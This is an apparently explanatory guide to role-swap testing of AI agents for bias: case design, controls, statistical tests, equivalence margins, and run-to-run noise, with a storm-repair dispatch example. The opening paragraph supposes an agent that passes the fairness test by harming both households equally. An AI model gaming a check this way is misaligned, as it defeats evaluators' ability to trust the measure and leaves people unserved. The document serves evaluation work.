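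Finally, an agent can pass the test by harming everyone equally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, without directly helping the other group. If the repair agent leaves both houses waiting every night, each role bears the harm in 100% of runs under both assignments, so *D* is zero. To expose this, the tester has to report how often each house waits as well as the difference. With one crew and two calls, only one household needs to wait, so whenever both wait, the agent could have avoided one of the waits.

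## How would one run a role-swap test on an AI agent?

To run a role-swap test on an AI agent, an evaluator gives it the same job twice in a simulated workplace, swapping the parties' roles the second time, and compares what it does. Two hundred cases are usually enough to detect a bias of about 8 percentage points towards one group. Showing that any bias is too small to matter takes many more cases, and long tasks make each run noisier and far more expensive.

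Programmers have long had to test software without knowing the right output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking how a program's outputs relate to each other. For example, verifying by hand that a program has found the shortest route across a large network is hard. But the distance from *x* to *y* should equal the distance from *y* to *x*, so if swapping the two ends changes the answer, the program has a bug. The paper noted that this check doesn't apply when links run in only one direction, because the way back may really be longer. A role-swap test is the same kind of check, and it has a similar limit. If a relevant fact about a person moves with them into the other role, the right decision may really change. The approach takes little effort because one relation can check any number of generated cases, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out.

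### Preparing the cases

Each case needs two parties with competing claims, something only one of them can have, and a full set of role facts. In the storm case, these facts include the indoor temperature, the newborn's age, whether the family has anywhere else to go, and whether the stock is insured. Most cases should be close calls, because a slight bias toward one party rarely changes an easy decision. For this reason, borderline profiles are the largest group among the 48 that *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses for hiring, lending and emergency triage. But Claude Haiku still approved 93.8% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the result. A short pilot can catch this problem. If the agent nearly always spares the same role, the evaluator should make the two claims more evenly matched.

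The test should put the facts where the agent would find them at work, such as in a customer database or a call log. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) edits such records in tau-bench, a simulation in which agents handle requests from a shop's customers. For each of 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name, city and postcode as the requester, listed either before or after the requester. In the storm case, the evaluator would swap Greta's and Omar's names in every record, including their e-mail addresses, since a leftover "greta@" would place Greta in both houses.

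Before the first run, whoever is accountable for the agent should list the relevant facts, and the evaluator should write down the names, the number of runs and the planned analysis. Morla and colleagues fixed their plan in advance but later changed one rule after noticing that it counted some evidence twice. They reported that four results stayed significant under the new rule and six under the old one. Readers can judge such a change only if the original plan was written down.

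### Runs and controls

A role swap is one of several kinds of run, and the others help to interpret it.

| Run | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | The same decision, apart from noise |
| Role swap | Greta and Omar trade places | The crew goes to the same house |
| Order | The file lists the calls in reverse | The crew goes to the same house |
| Harmless change | Greta becomes Hannah | The crew goes to the same house |
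| Relevant change | The cold house is now at 17°C, not 5°C | The crew goes to the flood |
| Planted bias | A program sometimes redirects the crew to Greta | The analysis finds the bias |

Two assignments and two listing orders make four versions of each case. An evaluator who can run only two of them can list the cold house first in both assignments for half of the cases and second in both for the other half. Any effect of the order then favours a house rather than a person, so it can't create a gap between Greta and Omar, as it can when Greta's call always comes first (see the previous section). If the agent represents one of the parties, the swap also has to change which person it represents, for the reasons given in the section on principals.

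The options' labels need the same care as their order. Zhou and colleagues tested models' symmetric moral consistency by swapping the text of the two options, their letters, or the whole lines. A model that always answers B scores as perfectly consistent if each letter moves with its text, but as perfectly inconsistent if only the letters or only the text are swapped. For Llama 2 13B, switching between two of these methods changed the consistency score by almost 80 points on the ambiguous dilemmas. Labeling two calls "Ticket A" and "Ticket B" could distort a dispatcher's results in the same way.

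The repeats measure the noise floor, which is how much the model's decisions vary when the request stays the same. They are still needed at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in how the model picks each next word. When Morla and colleagues sent a model the same request three times at temperature zero, it returned two different actions.

The evaluator should also interleave the runs of the different versions. If every run with Greta in the cold house is on Monday and every run with Omar there is on Tuesday, an overnight change to the provider's servers will look like bias. No significance test corrects for this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when two systems have each run only once, a small p-value describes those two runs and can't establish that the systems differ.

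Harmless changes show whether the agent reacts to any edit at all. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews replaced names with others from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If replacing Greta with Hannah changes as many decisions as swapping her with Omar, the evaluator has no reason to attribute the changes to what Omar's name signals. Agents can be sensitive to small edits. When Gupta (2026) reworded tasks in *ReliabilityBench* for agents that booked flights, scheduled meetings and handled orders, the agents' success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Some of the rewordings added distractions or corrected an instruction halfway through, so not all were harmless.

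Planting a known bias in a model shows whether the test can detect one. Morla and colleagues ran their analysis on a dummy model that took 25 points off the score of anyone with a name from one group, and on another that ignored names. The analysis had to find a gap in the first case and none in the second. But even a crude test would detect a bias as large as 25 points out of 100. It is better to plant a bias close to the smallest that matters, for example by redirecting the crew to Greta in 7% of the runs in which it would have gone to Omar.

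### Actions and words

The main result of each run should be what the agent did. The evaluator should save every tool call (a command the agent sends to other software, such as one that dispatches a crew), any money the agent moved, everyone it notified and the system's final state. The evaluator should also save the agent's stated choice, because an agent may say the crew is going to the cold house and then enter the wrong address.

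Gupta's test checks only the end state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat, not how the agent got there. This approach suits a role swap with one adjustment: rewording a task should normally leave the end state unchanged, but swapping the roles should exchange the parties in it. If the crew went to Greta's cold house in the original, it should go to Omar's cold house in the swapped version.

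Comparing the agent's written answers word for word would be useless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, and fewer than 5% of their final messages matched exactly. The sequence of tools was much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, the details inside each tool call, scored 0.69. This variation matters in a role-swap test, although Yagubyan considers it benign because it didn't predict failure. The address is an argument, so an agent can call exactly the same tools in both versions and still send the crew to a different house.

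The agent's messages can also differ in quality, so someone has to grade them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a way to do this at scale. A model receives paired prompts that request the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, and a second model judges whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 Maverick to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic now runs such an evaluation before every launch, and its later update on election safeguards reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

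The grader in the 2025 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. GPT-5 agreed with its judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This suggests the grading was consistent, although two models can share a bias. In the storm case, the evaluator could reduce that risk by removing the names before a grader compares what the agent told Greta when she had to wait with what it told Omar when he had to wait.

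### Two hundred cases

Suppose an evaluator has written 200 two-party cases. In every case, party A has a name from one list (Greta's) and party B a name from another (Omar's). The agent decides each case once in each assignment, with these results:

| Outcome over the two assignments | Cases |
|---|---|
| The same role is spared both times | 170 |
| Party A is spared both times | 22 |
| Party B is spared both times | 8 |

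The decision followed the role in 170 of the 200 cases and seemed to follow the person in the other 30. The flip rate is therefore 30/200 = 15%, and the net tilt towards A is (22 − 8)/200 = 7 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether a tilt this large could easily be chance. It ignores the 170 cases, because they favour nobody, and asks whether the other 30 are split more unevenly than 30 tosses of a fair coin would be. With *b* cases for A and *c* for B, the statistic is

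(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (22 − 8)²/(22 + 8) = 196/30 = 6.5.

A fair coin gives a value at least this large about 1% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.01). This is an approximation, and an exact calculation from the coin tosses gives 1.6%. Either way, the agent probably favours the people on A's list.

Now suppose that when the evaluator reruns identical cases, the decision changes 12% of the time. An agent that ignored names would then flip in about 24 of the 200 cases. The observed 30 flips exceed that by only 6, which is well within chance, so the flip rate alone would not show that names affect the agent's decisions.

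But noise can't explain the direction. Suppose an impartial agent spares the cold house with probability *p*, whoever lives there. It spares A both times if it spares the cold house when A lives there and the flooded house after A and B swap, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). It spares B both times if it makes the opposite choices, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*. These probabilities are equal, so noisy flips should split about evenly, and 22 to 8 is much more lopsided than that.

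As in the name-swap audits, opposite leanings in different types of case can cancel out in the overall tilt. The evaluator should therefore report the tilt for each type of case as well as overall, and the flip rate next to the noise floor.

McNemar's test also assumes the cases are independent. If the evaluator made the 200 cases by changing a few numbers in ten basic stories, one story that happens to suit A can produce most of the 22, and 1.6% greatly understates the real uncertainty.

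With several runs of each version, the evaluator can replace McNemar's test with a randomization test. For each case, the evaluator subtracts how often the agent spared B from how often it spared A. If names don't matter, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The evaluator then flips the signs at random 10,000 times and counts how often the average tilt is at least as large as the observed one. If noise is the only source of variation and the floor is 12%, running each version three times instead of once reduces the standard error of the tilt from 2.4 points to 1.4.

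### Showing that a tilt is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that an agent is impartial. Suppose another agent also flips in 30 cases, but 17 favour A and 13 favour B. The tilt is 2 points and McNemar's statistic is 16/30 ≈ 0.5. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large nearly half the time. But the 90% confidence interval for the tilt runs from −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the true tilt could still be 6 points.

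To support a claim of impartiality, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The test requires a margin, say 5 points, which is the largest tilt that whoever is accountable for the agent would tolerate. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses, that the tilt is at least 5 points towards A and that it is at least 5 points towards B. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the tilt is acceptably small. Equivalently, the whole 90% interval must lie between −5 and 5, so the agent with 17 and 13 doesn't pass.

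Passing takes a lot of data. With 200 cases and a flip rate of 15%, an agent with no tilt would pass only about one time in seven. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 510 cases, or about 3,200 with a margin of 2 points.

The audit by Morla and colleagues has the same limitation. They measured differences between groups against the random variation in a model's scores for the same person. Most of their lending and triage tests of Claude Haiku used 12 profiles with three runs each, which gave them a 92% chance of finding a difference of 0.8 standard deviations but only a 48% chance of finding one of 0.5. The others ran each profile only twice, which lowered those chances to 77% and 33%. The lending and triage results for Haiku are therefore good evidence against a large bias but weak evidence against a moderate one. They recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would find a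 difference of 0.5 about 97% of the time.

### More than two parties

Five households can occupy five houses in 120 ways, and running them all for every case is rarely worthwhile. Moving every household along by one house after each run puts each household in each house once in five runs. The evaluator should shuffle the starting order for each case, because otherwise the same household always moves into the house Greta has just left. With many more than five parties, even a full rotation may take too many runs, so the evaluator can draw a few assignments at random for each case instead.

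The gap *D* from the formal definition is the largest difference between any two assignments, so with many assignments, noise alone can make it large. Suppose an impartial agent leaves a certain house waiting half the time, and the evaluator runs each of the 120 assignments 20 times. The highest and lowest waiting rates for that house will typically differ by more than 50 points by chance.

Morla and colleagues made a milder version of this mistake in an early draft and corrected it. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the difference between two identical runs, and they took the resulting ratio of 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. But six random draws have a wider spread on average than two. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected ratio without any bias is 1.5 for three groups, 2.25 for six and 2.73 for ten, so almost the entire finding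 was an artefact. Four small differences remained in the corrected analysis, all in hiring. In each, names typical of white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

A better measure for several parties is how often each one bears the harm, averaged over a full rotation in which every party occupies every house. The evaluator can then shuffle the names within each case many times and count how often the shuffled averages differ by at least as much as the actual ones.

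### Reporting both kinds of error

Swapping names reveals only improper differences. To count missed differences, the evaluator also needs cases in which a fact on the list changes enough to change the right decision. The invented results below compare two agents on the 200 role swaps and 100 of these cases. One agent always gives each house half of the crew's night, and the other weighs the facts.

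| | Always equal | Sensitive to context |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed when only the names did | 0% | 15% |
| Decision changed when nothing did (noise floor) | 0% | 12% |
| Net tilt towards A | 0 points | 7 points |
| Decision stayed the same when a relevant fact changed | 100% | 9% |
| Decision changed the wrong way when a relevant fact changed | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row shows that the equal agent gives a warm house as much help as a freezing one. On the first three rows alone, it would look ideal. The other agent's 7-point tilt is a real fault, but its developer could try to remove it while keeping the agent's ability to recognise an emergency. Combining the rows into one score would require deciding how many missed emergencies are as bad as one case of favouritism, and the evaluator has no special authority to decide that.

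In software testing, this pairing goes back at least to CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Its invariance tests change something in the input that shouldn't affect the output, and its directional tests change something that should move the output in a known direction. When they tested Google's sentiment analyser, which rates how positive a text is, changing only a person's name altered the rating of 15.1% of tweets. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the rating noticeably more positive for 34.6% of them.

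CheckList also includes a small role-swap test with correct answers. Given a sentence such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", a question-answering model wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the man and the woman traded places, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time. Few role-swap tests have correct answers, but an evaluator can include some cases that do, to check that the agent understands who is in which role.

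*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) shows why it helps to report both kinds of change side by side. The researchers had 37 models answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees, then changed one fact about each employee. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and non-managers. Changing the person's gender moved them by only 0.06. The manager result shows that the models used the descriptions, so the small effect of gender can't be explained by the models ignoring them altogether.

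### Which tests have agents taken?

CheckList, the symmetric moral consistency test and Anthropic's paired prompts all evaluate single answers. Each decision in Morla and colleagues' study was also one reply from a model, though they call their subjects agents. One version let the model ask for more information, but no tool ran and the model received nothing back.

The agents in Gupta's study, Yagubyan's study and the study with the duplicate customers used tools, but none of these experiments swapped two people with competing claims. Researchers have therefore tested only separate parts of the method on agents that act, and an evaluator would have to combine them.

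Results from single answers may not carry over to agents, because how often a model misses a relevant difference between cases can depend heavily on whether it looks things up before deciding. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tested six models, with and without tools, on 100 changes to clinical cases that each called for a different response. Without tools, GPT-5 responded wrongly to 89% of the changes and GPT-5.4 to 93%. Tools lowered the rate of wrong responses by 6 to 30 percentage points in the other five models, but by only 3 points in GPT-5.4.

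### What long tasks add

Long tasks are much noisier than single answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents try to fix the same 500 software problems ten times in each of twelve set-ups. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, even though each score averaged 500 tasks. Results on individual tasks varied far more. One agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so its result changed between attempts on 37% of tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim and then 0.10 on the same claim two runs later.

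Some of this variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists as sources ambiguous instructions, delays and limits in the software the agent uses, and the scoring itself. It recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variation that comes from differences between cases rather than between repeats of the same case. A low value means that a single run reveals little about how the agent handles a particular case.

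Noise also raises the cost of the test, because the number of cases an equivalence test needs grows in proportion to the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, a margin of 5 points takes about 1,370 cases instead of 510. Agent runs also cost more than single replies. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 single-reply decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5, or about 0.2 cents each. They cite another team that spent nearly $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 each. At those prices, running 510 single-reply cases in both assignments costs about $2, and running 1,370 agent cases in both costs about $5,000.

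Two runs can also end up presenting different cases, and spending more money doesn't solve this problem. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverge within the first few per cent of their text, and that small early differences then lead to quite different strategies. If the agent phones Greta first in one run and checks the weather first in another, it may be looking at different facts by the time it assigns the crew.

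To address this, the evaluator can save a run just before the crew is assigned, swap the names throughout a copy of the record, and let the agent continue many times from each version. This isolates the final decision and makes each run shorter and cheaper. But it would miss an agent that never opened Omar's file, so the evaluator should also run some cases from the beginning and compare what the agent looked up about each household.
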